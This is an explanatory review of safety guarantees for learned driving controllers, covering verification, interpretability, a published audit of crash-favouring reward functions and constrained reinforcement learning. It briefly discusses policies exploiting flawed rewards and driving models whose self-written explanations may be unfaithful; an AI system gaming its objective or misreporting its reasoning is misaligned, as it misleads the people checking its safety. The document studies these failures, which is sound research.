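# Safety guarantees for learned controllers in self-driving cars and other cyber-physical systems, and the role of interpretability

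## Learned controllers and what a safety guarantee says

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and control physical equipment, such as a car, an aircraft or a power grid. For decades engineers wrote the control rule by hand, as a formula or a list of conditions. A learned controller, or policy, is a control rule produced by training. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its actions resemble recorded examples or earn a high score in simulation. Learned controllers can handle traffic that nobody has managed to write rules for, but they are hard to check. An engineer can learn almost nothing about what the car will do at the next junction from reading the network's numbers, and a test drive covers only the situations that arise during it. Researchers, manufacturers and regulators therefore use several kinds of evidence that such a controller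 is safe, from mathematical proof to crash statistics.

### One car following another

Following another car in the same lane is one of the simplest driving tasks, but it already involves much of the difficulty of guaranteeing safety. Several times a second, sensors measure the gap and the speeds, the controller picks an acceleration, and the car speeds up or slows down, which changes the next measurement. Engineers call this a closed loop. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, because mistaking a dog for a cat doesn't change the next photograph. But when a controller brakes late, it faces a smaller gap half a second later as a result. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) traces much of the trouble with guarantees to this feedback. A policy affects the situations it later meets, so errors too small to matter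 at any single step can add up to a crash.

The standard mathematical description of the loop is the Markov decision process, which a real planner can illustrate. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a car-following planner that Motional drove on public roads around Las Vegas. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. In TreeIRL, it contains the position, speed and acceleration of the car and the one ahead, the time, the speed limit and the farthest point the car may reach, such as a red light. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) uses only the car's own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, the gap between them and a safe time gap. Neither list includes a car in the next lane, so a policy that receives only these numbers cannot anticipate a cut-in.

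The *action* is whatever the controller chooses at each step. In TreeIRL that is one of five values of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and each step lasts half a second. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step. Tomov and colleagues define it as the negative of a sum of penalties. The penalties include 0.2 times the squared acceleration for discomfort, 0.1 times the difference from the speed limit for slow progress and 10 times the squared speed difference for a collision, with further terms for jerk, clearance and stopping position. A step at 10 metres per second below the limit adds a speed penalty of 1, and a step in collision at a closing speed of 5 metres per second adds a collision penalty of 250. A person chose these weights, which determine how the controller trades harm against delay.

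In symbols, the process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, a reward R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *expected return* of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

where E is the average over everything that chance decides, such as what the leading driver does. The discount makes later rewards count for less. TreeIRL uses γ = 0.99, so a penalty eight seconds (16 steps) ahead weighs 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 percent, of the same penalty now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real traffic satisfies this only roughly: a leader who has been weaving for the last minute is a different prospect from a steady one, even at the same gap and speed.

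### Training a driving policy

The older method is imitation. Logs of human driving supply pairs of a situation and what the driver did, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles the driver's. This works well in ordinary traffic. Its best-known weakness comes from the closed loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy that strays a little from human behaviour enters states that are rare in the logs, makes worse choices there, and strays further. Careful drivers seldom let the gap to the car ahead shrink to ten metres on a motorway, so their logs contain few examples of how to recover from it. Aggressive cut-ins and jaywalkers are also rare in the data because they are rare on the road.

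In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy drives in a simulator and collects rewards and penalties, and training shifts it towards actions with a higher expected return. Tomov and colleagues trained a small network this way for 40 million steps, with steady lead cars, hard stops, stop-and-go traffic and sudden cut-ins. The policy learns from the consequences of its own mistakes, including crashes, which do no real harm in a simulator. The difficulty is in designing a good reward and a realistic simulator. Tomov and colleagues note that the policy can learn to ignore the risk of a rear collision if the simulated cars behind it always react by simple rules. It can become too cautious about that risk if those cars replay a recording and cannot react.

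Many developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, recommend starting with imitation to teach normal driving habits, then refining the policy with reinforcement learning to pursue long-range aims such as safety margins. Some recent systems do not copy human driving at all. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, train a policy on synthetic data alone through self-play, in which the policy also controls the other simulated cars. Wang (2026), in *DriveZero*, first uses reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" with information that a real car would lack, then trains a camera-only planner to imitate the teacher. Real driving logs supply the scenes for this training, but not the behaviour to copy.

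### Separate modules or one network

A traditional self-driving system is a sequence of modules. Perception finds the objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can test each module separately, but the connections between modules are weak points. Guan and colleagues point out that developers may tune a perception module for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and that a planner may work from a summary that omits information the sensors captured.

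End-to-end systems address this by training the whole chain for the final driving behaviour. In the narrow sense, the term means a single network that maps camera pixels to steering commands. Guan and colleagues prefer a wider sense, in which the system may still produce object lists, maps or predicted paths along the way, as long as training couples them to the plan. The difference matters for guarantees because a rule about the gap to the vehicle ahead needs a quantity that represents the gap. A system with an object list contains such a quantity, though its value may be wrong. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering need not contain one in a form that an outside check could use.

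Developers in 2026 differ in how much they rely on end-to-end learning. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the British company Wayve and Tesla take the end-to-end approach, while Waymo combines end-to-end learning with maps and hand-written rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained as a whole but still outputs objects and road elements. The company also uses reinforcement learning in simulation and a learned "critic" that grades the driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a run-time filter, an independent layer on the car that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer AI-based too, so it needs its own safety evidence. 日経ビジネス電子版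 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit, describes an Nvidia design that runs a classical system and a reasoning model side by side, with an arbitration layer that chooses between their trajectories. Architecture alone does not show which car is safer, and Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, declined in the Reuters story to rank the approaches.

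### Specification, assumptions, strength

"This car is safe" is too vague to check, even under a general definition of safety such as low risk of harm and low uncertainty about that risk. A safety guarantee needs a specification of exactly what must or must never happen, a set of assumptions about the world, and a strength, which is either certainty or a stated probability.

A standard car-following benchmark illustrates all of them. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a version whose specification requires the gap in metres to be at least 10 + 1.4 × the follower's speed in metres per second. At 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour, that is 52 metres. The assumptions are that the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, with the follower travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the leader about 2 metres per second faster, and that the leader brakes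 steadily at roughly 2 metres per second squared. They also set the period covered, which is five seconds. The strength of the guarantee is certainty, meaning that the specification has to hold for every starting state in those ranges.

The benchmark also makes assumptions that are easier to miss. Its controller receives the gap and speeds without sensor error, and no gust or slippery patch disturbs the cars. The organisers posed the problem in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues convert it to steps of a tenth of a second, so a proof holds for the stepped model. A camera-based controller requires even stronger assumptions. Akinwande and colleagues analyse a camera-based emergency-braking system in which a generative network replaces the camera and produces an image for each distance. Any guarantee applies to a real car only to the extent that the generated images cover what a real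 camera would record.

A small change in the assumptions can make the claim false. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) defines the safe distance for a harsher case, in which the follower must avoid a collision even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The leader brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking in TreeIRL's model, and the follower reacts after one second and brakes at only 5 metres per second squared. The leader needs 30² / (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop. The follower travels 30 metres before reacting and another 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres while braking. The gap must therefore be at least 56 metres, so the 52 metres that the benchmark accepts would end in a crash. If both cars could brake equally hard, a gap of 30 metres would be enough.

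Safety guarantees also vary in strength. Marzari and colleagues divide the field into formal methods, which aim to reach a verdict for every case under their assumptions, and probabilistic methods, which bound the probability of a violation. A formal method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its assumptions hold. A probabilistic claim might be that, with 99 percent confidence, fewer than one drive in ten thousand breaks the rule. That claim's assumptions include the mix of drives, which would be different in a city with different weather or drivers.

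### One decision or a whole drive

Specifications also differ in how much time they cover. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a small robot that navigates by lidar, a laser distance sensor. Its network gives a score to each of three actions, forward (y₀), left (y₁) and right (y₂), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. With an obstacle directly ahead, it must never choose "forward". To make this precise, take the sensor readings for that scene and let X be the set of all readings that differ from them by no more than a fixed amount of noise. The property is then

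for every x in X: max(y₁, y₂) > y₀.

This claim covers only one decision, not what happens next. Neural network verifiers, programs that analyse a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs, can therefore check it without a model of the robot's surroundings.

The claim about a whole drive is that, from every starting state in a set X₀, the robot never enters a collision state at any later time:

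for every s₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0: s_t is not in S_unsafe.

Now the analysis has to include how the robot moves and how the world responds. Akinwande and colleagues make the same distinction between open-loop verification, which certifies the network alone, and closed-loop verification, which certifies the network and the physical system together.

Neither claim implies the other. A robot that never drives at the obstacle in front of it may still turn left into a wall. Similarly, a car-following controller might obey the one-decision rule "never accelerate when the gap is below 52 metres" and still crash. If the leader brakes and the car behind holds its speed, that car follows the rule at every step until it hits the leader. Conversely, a robot that chooses "forward" once, with the obstacle still three metres away, breaks its rule but need not harm anything. The whole-drive claim is closer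 to what passengers care about, but it is much harder to establish, and in practice it often covers only a limited time, such as five seconds, or 150 metres of road at 30 metres per second.

### Three meanings of interpretability

Nissan plans to use Wayve's system, and Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions." People who ask for interpretability may want any of three things.

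Some controllers are decision rules that a person can read. The intelligent driver model, a hand-written formula that Tomov and colleagues compare with their planner, computes the acceleration that keeps a safe distance to the car ahead. Anyone with the formula can work out what the car will do at a given gap and speed. If training produces a small enough policy, such as a short decision tree, people can read the learned controller itself in the same way.

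A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque network's decision, produced after training by a separate method that leaves the network unchanged. For example, a heat map over the camera image might mark the brake lights of the car ahead as the reason for slowing down. The heat map is faithful only if the brake lights really caused the braking, and it can look convincing even if they didn't. Explanations that a driving model writes about itself, which Nvidia advertises as a feature of its Alpamayo 2 Super, are not post hoc in this strict sense, but they can also be unfaithful because the words and the trajectory could come from different computations.

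Researchers can also analyse the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it drives. They might find a pattern in these numbers that rises and falls with the gap to the vehicle ahead. This would show that the network carries information about the gap, but not that it uses that information to decide when to brake. To test that, researchers would change the pattern while keeping the camera image the same, and see whether the car brakes.

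## Arguments that one score cannot define safe driving

Reinforcement learning evaluates a driving policy by one number, its expected return. Many researchers doubt that such a number can define safe driving, but for different reasons. Some hold that no single number can represent what people want from a car. Others accept that a suitable number may exist but think nobody can write it down. A separate objection is that a policy that maximises an expected value can do badly in situations its designer knew nothing about. These objections rest on different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

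### What an average leaves out

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) borrow a definition of safety from engineering. An outcome is a harm only if the loss to people passes some threshold, so a collision is a safety matter but a bad film recommendation is not. Safety means reducing both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it. Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more information could in principle remove, such as not knowing how often lorries shed their loads on a particular road.

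Ordinary training targets only a stand-in for risk. Given m recorded examples, each with a situation xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, it looks for the rule h with the smallest average loss:

(1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

The loss L measures how far the rule's output is from the correct answer. For a planner that imitates people, x is the traffic scene and y is what the human driver did.

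Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why a low average loss can coexist with high risk. The examples may come from a different mix of situations than the car will meet. Even if the mix is right, the data may lack rare situations, where the network's output depends on its built-in assumptions instead of evidence. The loss may also not reflect harm. Half a metre of error in a planned path hardly matters on an empty road but can kill a cyclist, and the squared error is the same in both cases. An average also describes a very long run of drives, while a real car makes a limited number, and its record can be much worse.

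Some decision theorists, as Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge, would answer that all uncertainty is a matter of probability, so the designer should include it in the average. In the earlier car-following example, the safe gap is 30 metres if the cars have equal brakes and 56 metres if the follower's are weaker. Suppose the simulator gives both cars the same brakes, and the designer subtracts 1 point for keeping the longer gap and 1,000 for a crash. The 30-metre policy never crashes in this simulator, so it gets the better score. If the designer adds the weak-brake case with probability q, and the leader brakes hard, the 30-metre policy loses 1,000q points on average and the 56-metre policy loses 1. The longer gap then scores better whenever q is above one in a thousand.

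That is a good answer if the designer knows q. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an alternative that does not require q, modelled on the safety margins of mechanical engineering. For each possible condition θ, the designer calculates how far the policy's loss R(h, θ) exceeds the loss R*(θ) of the best policy for that condition, then picks the policy whose largest excess is smallest. The 30-metre policy has an excess of 0 with equal brakes and 999 with weak ones. The 56-metre policy has excesses of 1 and 0, so the designer picks it whatever the value of q. The drawback is too much caution, since a car designed for enough remote conditions will barely move.

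Both methods still give each policy a single number, so the complaint about averages is not really an objection to single numbers. But both methods work only if the designer has thought of weak brakes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this kind of gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and use it in their calculations. They can't do this when a problem is incompletely formalised, because its mathematical statement omits something that matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability in these cases, and define it as the ability to explain a system in terms that a human understands. They exempt systems whose mistakes have minor consequences, and systems for problems that engineers have studied and validated thoroughly.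 Their examples of systems that need no explanation include aircraft collision avoidance, which has also become a test case for computer proofs about neural networks.

Driving fits several of their reasons for wanting explanations. Nobody can list every scenario in which a car might fail, the training objective may be only a proxy for the real goal, and two clear aims may conflict with no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Explanations are less necessary when the question is precise. If an engineer wants to know which sensor inputs make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres, a program can search for them without explaining anything. "Safe urban driving" has no such precise definition. A person who can follow the car's reasons might notice a bad one that no test was designed to catch, such as braking at a junction because of a particular billboard.

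Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is conceptual, and they offer no experiment to support it. They make a good case that a score can leave gaps that only human judgement is likely to find. However, explanations may not help people find these gaps, because the explanation may be unfaithful or the reader may miss the flaw.

### Published rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests how incomplete a driving objective can be. Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined 10 closely, usually with help from the researchers who had designed the rewards. They could calculate scores for nine of the ten, and in the tenth, a collision appears to be impossible.

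The main test compares two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone involved would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total. Excluding one designed for a racing video game, the count is six of eight. Another of the seven subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but added the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car gains 100 points in less than two tenths of a second.

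For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked would score better. One of them covers crossing an intersection, where a crash scores −10.1, waiting until time runs out scores −1 and a successful crossing scores 0.8. If p is the share of successful crossings, driving and waiting are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 83 percent. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would still score better than one that waited. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this reward tolerates a crash every 110 metres. The other reward tolerates about one per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's.

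### How large the crash penalty would have to be

One of the seven failing rewards, designed by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde for a city-driving simulator, shows what a repair would involve. It gives up to 1 point per step (a tenth of a second) for driving at the desired speed, and subtracts points for straying from the ideal path and 1 point for a crash. Knox and colleagues assume a trip of one kilometre at 30 kilometres an hour, which takes 120 seconds, or 1,200 steps. A perfect trip therefore scores 1,200, and a crash halfway scores 600 − 1 = 599. A parked car still earns a quarter of a point per step, because the speed term is 1 − 30/40. They also assume that the simulator ends the attempt after 10 seconds, so idling scores 25. Without that cutoff, idling for the full two minutes would score 300, which is still less than crashing halfway.

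Now replace the penalty of 1 with an unknown penalty c, and suppose the car completes N trips for every crash. Those N + 1 trips score 1200N + 600 − c in total. Staying parked each time would score 25(N + 1). The two are equal when

1200N + 600 − c = 25N + 25, so c = 1175N + 575.

With N = 0, the formula gives 575, so with any smaller penalty, driving scores higher than staying parked even if a crash is certain. For the car to stay parked unless it can complete a million trips per crash, the penalty must be about 1.175 billion points, compared with 1 in the published reward.

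Training with the published reward still gives a policy an incentive to avoid crashes when doing so loses little reward. A crash stops the car from collecting more reward, so a crash halfway scores half as much as a completed trip. The flaw matters when every way of making the trip is dangerous. In fog so thick that half of all trips end in a crash at the midpoint, driving scores about 900 on average, so a policy that maximised this reward would set off anyway.

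Such a large penalty also makes learning harder. Early in training, a policy that crashes halfway through every second trip would average about −587 million points per trip, compared with 25 for staying parked. The quickest way to improve the score is to stop driving, but then the car can't gather the experience it needs to drive well. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem as an objection to their own test.

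The opposite problem appears once the policy is good. If it crashes about once in a million trips, a batch of 10,000 practice trips has about a 99 percent chance of containing no crash, and the average score is then 1,200. In the remaining cases, a single crash lowers the average to about −116,000. A batch's score therefore depends mostly on luck and is a poor guide to whether the latest change made the policy safer.

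Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. They do not show that this solves the problem, leaving that to later work. Another option is constrained reinforcement learning, which takes crashes out of the sum and limits them separately.

Published crash penalties may be so small because of how researchers design rewards. Eight of the research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. A small penalty also makes it easier for a policy to keep moving and learning early in training. The resulting weights partly reflect what suited the learning algorithm rather than how bad a crash is.

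Some other flaws are harder to fix by changing a weight. At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards for particular ways of driving as well as for good outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. If the reward is based on the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. A full score would also have to cover fuel, wear, traffic law, comfort and the interests of people outside the car, and some of these vary from place to place.

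The audit covers only ten papers, which Knox and colleagues chose arbitrarily. They had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, and they studied research rewards from around 2017 to 2020, not the objectives used in commercial cars. The audit cannot show that a correct reward is impossible to write, but it does show that specialists repeatedly got one of the easiest comparisons in driving wrong in published papers. Knox and colleagues found these mistakes by calculating a few totals by hand, without running any policies.

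### What a single reward can express

Even if a designer knows exactly what the car should do, a reward may not be able to capture it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Most formal results about this hypothesis concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and sometimes the next state).

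*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks. In one of its examples, a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. In a smaller version of this task, a delivery robot meets oncoming robots at two doorways in turn, and may keep left at both or right at both, but must not mix them. If a reward makes both permitted policies optimal, then left and right must each earn the maximum at each doorway. Keeping left at the first and right at the second therefore also earns the maximum, although the task forbids it.

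The fix is to add the robot's earlier choice to the state, so that the reward can penalise a switch. The problem is therefore that the state omits this choice, not that the reward is a single number.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finite environments with known rules that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they tried it on randomly chosen tasks in very small environments, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly every setting. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

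Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach stronger conclusions by using a stricter standard. In their main results, a reward expresses an objective only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the objective does. They point out that some Markov reward can always make a chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward's ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

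By this standard, several objectives can be merged into one Markov reward only if the merged objective is a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out giving safety strict priority over speed, maximising speed subject to a minimum level of safety, and judging a policy by its worst score. It also rules out the usual forms of risk aversion. For example, a designer may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists represent this preference by applying a curved function to the total, but Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward has that effect in general.

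Skalse and Abate also consider tasks that depend on what the agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to the start. Safe following distance is a rule of this type, because the car must always be able to stop in time if the leader brakes. For one car with known brakes, the designer can turn the rule into a penalty for gaps below 30 metres, but if the brakes are weaker, the penalty has to start at 56 metres. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express such a task in all environments, although an ordinary reward can express it in any one known environment.

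### Strict priority and the continuity axiom

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward can represent preferences between gambles over possible histories if and only if those preferences obey five axioms. The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step. It also has a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

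- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives if both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
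- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Strict priority for safety breaks continuity. Let A be arriving on time, B staying parked and C crashing, and consider a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If avoiding crashes has strict priority, the gamble is worse than staying parked whenever p is below 1, because some chance of a crash remains. At p = 1 the gamble is better, so no value of p makes the two equally good. With a finite penalty, some value of p always does. In the earlier example, the car scores better by driving once N exceeds (c − 575)/1175. Increasing c raises this threshold but never removes it.

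The impossibility depends on having policies whose crash risks differ by arbitrarily small amounts. A finite list of policies has a smallest nonzero difference in risk, so a large enough penalty for crashes would rank them in the same order as strict priority. In practice, the penalty would probably have to be enormous, which brings back the difficulties with learning.

Limits on average risk can break independence instead. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, and a similar one can be constructed for driving. Suppose a company wants the fastest service that has at most one crash per million trips. A cautious policy has 0.5 crashes per million and a fast one has 1.5, so the company must choose the cautious policy. Now suppose that half of all trips move to a private track where crashes never happen. The averages fall to 0.25 and 0.75, both within the limit, so the company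 now prefers the fast policy for the remaining trips, even though nothing about those trips has changed. This may be as much a reason to distrust limits on averages as to distrust rewards.

People probably don't want strict priority either. A car that put minimizing crash risk above everything else would never drive, and anyone who rides in a car accepts a small risk for convenience. Governments make such trades explicitly. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which prices a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death at $11.60. Strict priority is more plausible for rules that a planned path either obeys or breaks, such as ranking staying off the pavement above staying in the lane.

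### The dispute over whether one reward is enough

The best-known defence of a single reward is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Silver and colleagues argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also expect a method for the general problem to work on special cases, while methods built for special cases usually don't generalise. The theorem by Skalse and Abate limits the point about risk but does not refute it. Bowling and colleagues note that a risk-averse goal can become expressible if the state includes more of the history. Even if maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, that behaviour may not be safe.

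Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply to Silver and colleagues that multiple rewards are the general case and a single reward is the special case. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods that handle several rewards also handle one. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. They also argue that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. With any weights that sum to 1, one of the extreme policies gets at least 5 and the balanced one gets 4, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced policy.

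This last argument is weaker if the car may choose its policy at random. Tossing a coin before each trip to pick one of the extreme policies gives average scores of (5, 5), which are both higher than the balanced policy's. Few passengers would want a car that is reckless on about half its trips, but this is again an objection to judging policies by averages, and it still applies when two averages are kept separate instead of combined into one.

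A deeper objection is that some goods may have no exchange rate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Someone might have no view about how much extra risk to a passenger would justify a given reduction in risk to a pedestrian. Such preferences violate the completeness axiom, and adding more rewards does not supply the missing view. The car will still brake or swerve, so its software resolves the conflict whether or not anybody has thought about it.

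Despite the results of their audit, Knox and colleagues think a single measure of utility is worth seeking. They suggest expressing every effect of a drive in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. In the earlier example, suppose completing a one-kilometre trip is worth one dollar more than staying parked. One dollar is then 1,175 points, and a death valued at $11.6 million subtracts about 13.6 billion points. People can dispute the dollar value, but they can at least see what it means. Knox and colleagues also see uses for methods with several objectives, for example when fuel prices change. But somebody often has to choose the weights before the car drives, and can make the same mistakes the audit found.

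The strongest of the three claims is that nobody can write down a single number that represents what people want. The evidence for it is limited, but Knox and colleagues also found no established way to measure how well a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, so even a designer who wrote down the right reward would struggle to show that it was right. The claim that no such number can exist is weaker. The theorems are correct, but adding information to the state avoids several of them, and people do not give small risks the strict priority that the theorems exclude. The theorems do rule out a single fixed reward that expresses safe following distance for every car and road.

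The objection to averages still partly holds. Designers can add probabilities or margins for the dangers they have listed, but not for those they have missed, and the missed dangers also make the reward hard to write. A high score in training is therefore good evidence of safety only if someone has separately checked that the reward and the simulator include the ways the car could hurt people.

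## Training experiments with constraints and ranked rules

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer defines a cost separate from the reward, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and chooses the highest acceptable average, d. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward and J_C(π) the expected total cost. The designer no longer has to express a crash in reward points, which is where most of the rewards in the audit by Knox and colleagues went wrong.

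### How training sets the price of a crash

The most widely used algorithms turn the problem back into one with a single score, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the weight on each unit of cost, and the algorithm adjusts it during training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

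1. The policy drives a batch of simulated trips, and the program records the reward and cost.
2. The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward minus λ times cost.
3. It compares the batch's average cost Ĵ_C with the limit and sets λ to max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d)), where α is a step size.
4. It repeats the cycle with the new policy and the new price.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first has a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first, which breaks the limit. If a penalty of λ is subtracted for each unit of cost, the policies score 90 − 12λ and 70 − 5λ, and the second scores higher once λ exceeds 20/7, or about 2.86.

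Suppose these are the only two policies, α is 0.1 and λ starts at 2. The algorithm picks the higher-cost policy, which exceeds the limit by 4, so λ rises to 2.4, 2.8 and then 3.2. The algorithm then switches to the lower-cost policy, whose cost is 3 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 a round until the algorithm switches back. In the long run it uses the higher-cost policy in three rounds out of seven, and the average cost equals the limit of 8. Real policies change more gradually, but the multiplier can still swing like this, and the policy that ends up in the car may depend on when training stops.

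Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, point out that the size of each policy update grows with the multiplier λ, so if violations persist, λ keeps rising and the updates become erratic. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method from 2017, estimates before each update whether the changed policy would still meet the limit, so it doesn't need to search gradually for a multiplier. Recent driving papers mostly use it as a baseline.

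### What the limit promises

A limit of 0.01 collisions per trip allows one crash in every hundred trips, even if that crash is fatal. It also allows the crashes to be concentrated in certain conditions. If a fifth of all trips are at night, a car that never crashes by day can crash on one night trip in twenty and still meet the limit.

The algorithm can enforce even a limit on the average crash rate only as accurately as it estimates that rate. If the policy crashes on 2 percent of trips, twice the limit, a batch of 100 trips will still contain at most one crash about 40 percent of the time. The algorithm will then leave the penalty for crashes unchanged or lower it.

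Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report policies that met a cost limit on average but exceeded it in some episodes. On a simulated racetrack with a limit of 25 per episode, two policies trained with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) had a mean cost of 13.15, but 7 of their 40 test episodes exceeded 25, and one exceeded 100. The mean was low partly because the cars barely moved, and no policy in the study completed a single stage of the route.

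One remedy is to vary the penalty from state to state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard method penalises violations across all states with a single multiplier. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes an alternative multiplier, λ(s), that depends on the state. It can be high beside a crowded crossing and zero on an empty road. But a network has to learn these multipliers too, and it has the least data for situations that rarely occur.

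### Violations during and after training

Controllers trained with safety constraints can still violate them often while learning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that simulated car robots trained with the classic multiplier update had violation rates of 90, 47 and 81 percent on three tasks. An update borrowed from control engineering, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, reduced these rates to 50, 21 and 47 percent. These are still too high for a car learning on a public road. By contrast, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* reports nearly collision-free training on almost all of its simulated highway tasks.

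If all the learning happens in a simulator, violations after training matter more than violations during it. Tetteh and Fleming tested PPO-Lagrangian in the driving simulator MetaDrive, on scenarios from the same pool used for training. The policies exceeded the cost limit in 18 percent of episodes in light traffic, 33 percent in medium traffic and 39 percent in the densest traffic on the largest map. In the last setting, the cost was more than four times the limit in 32 percent of episodes.

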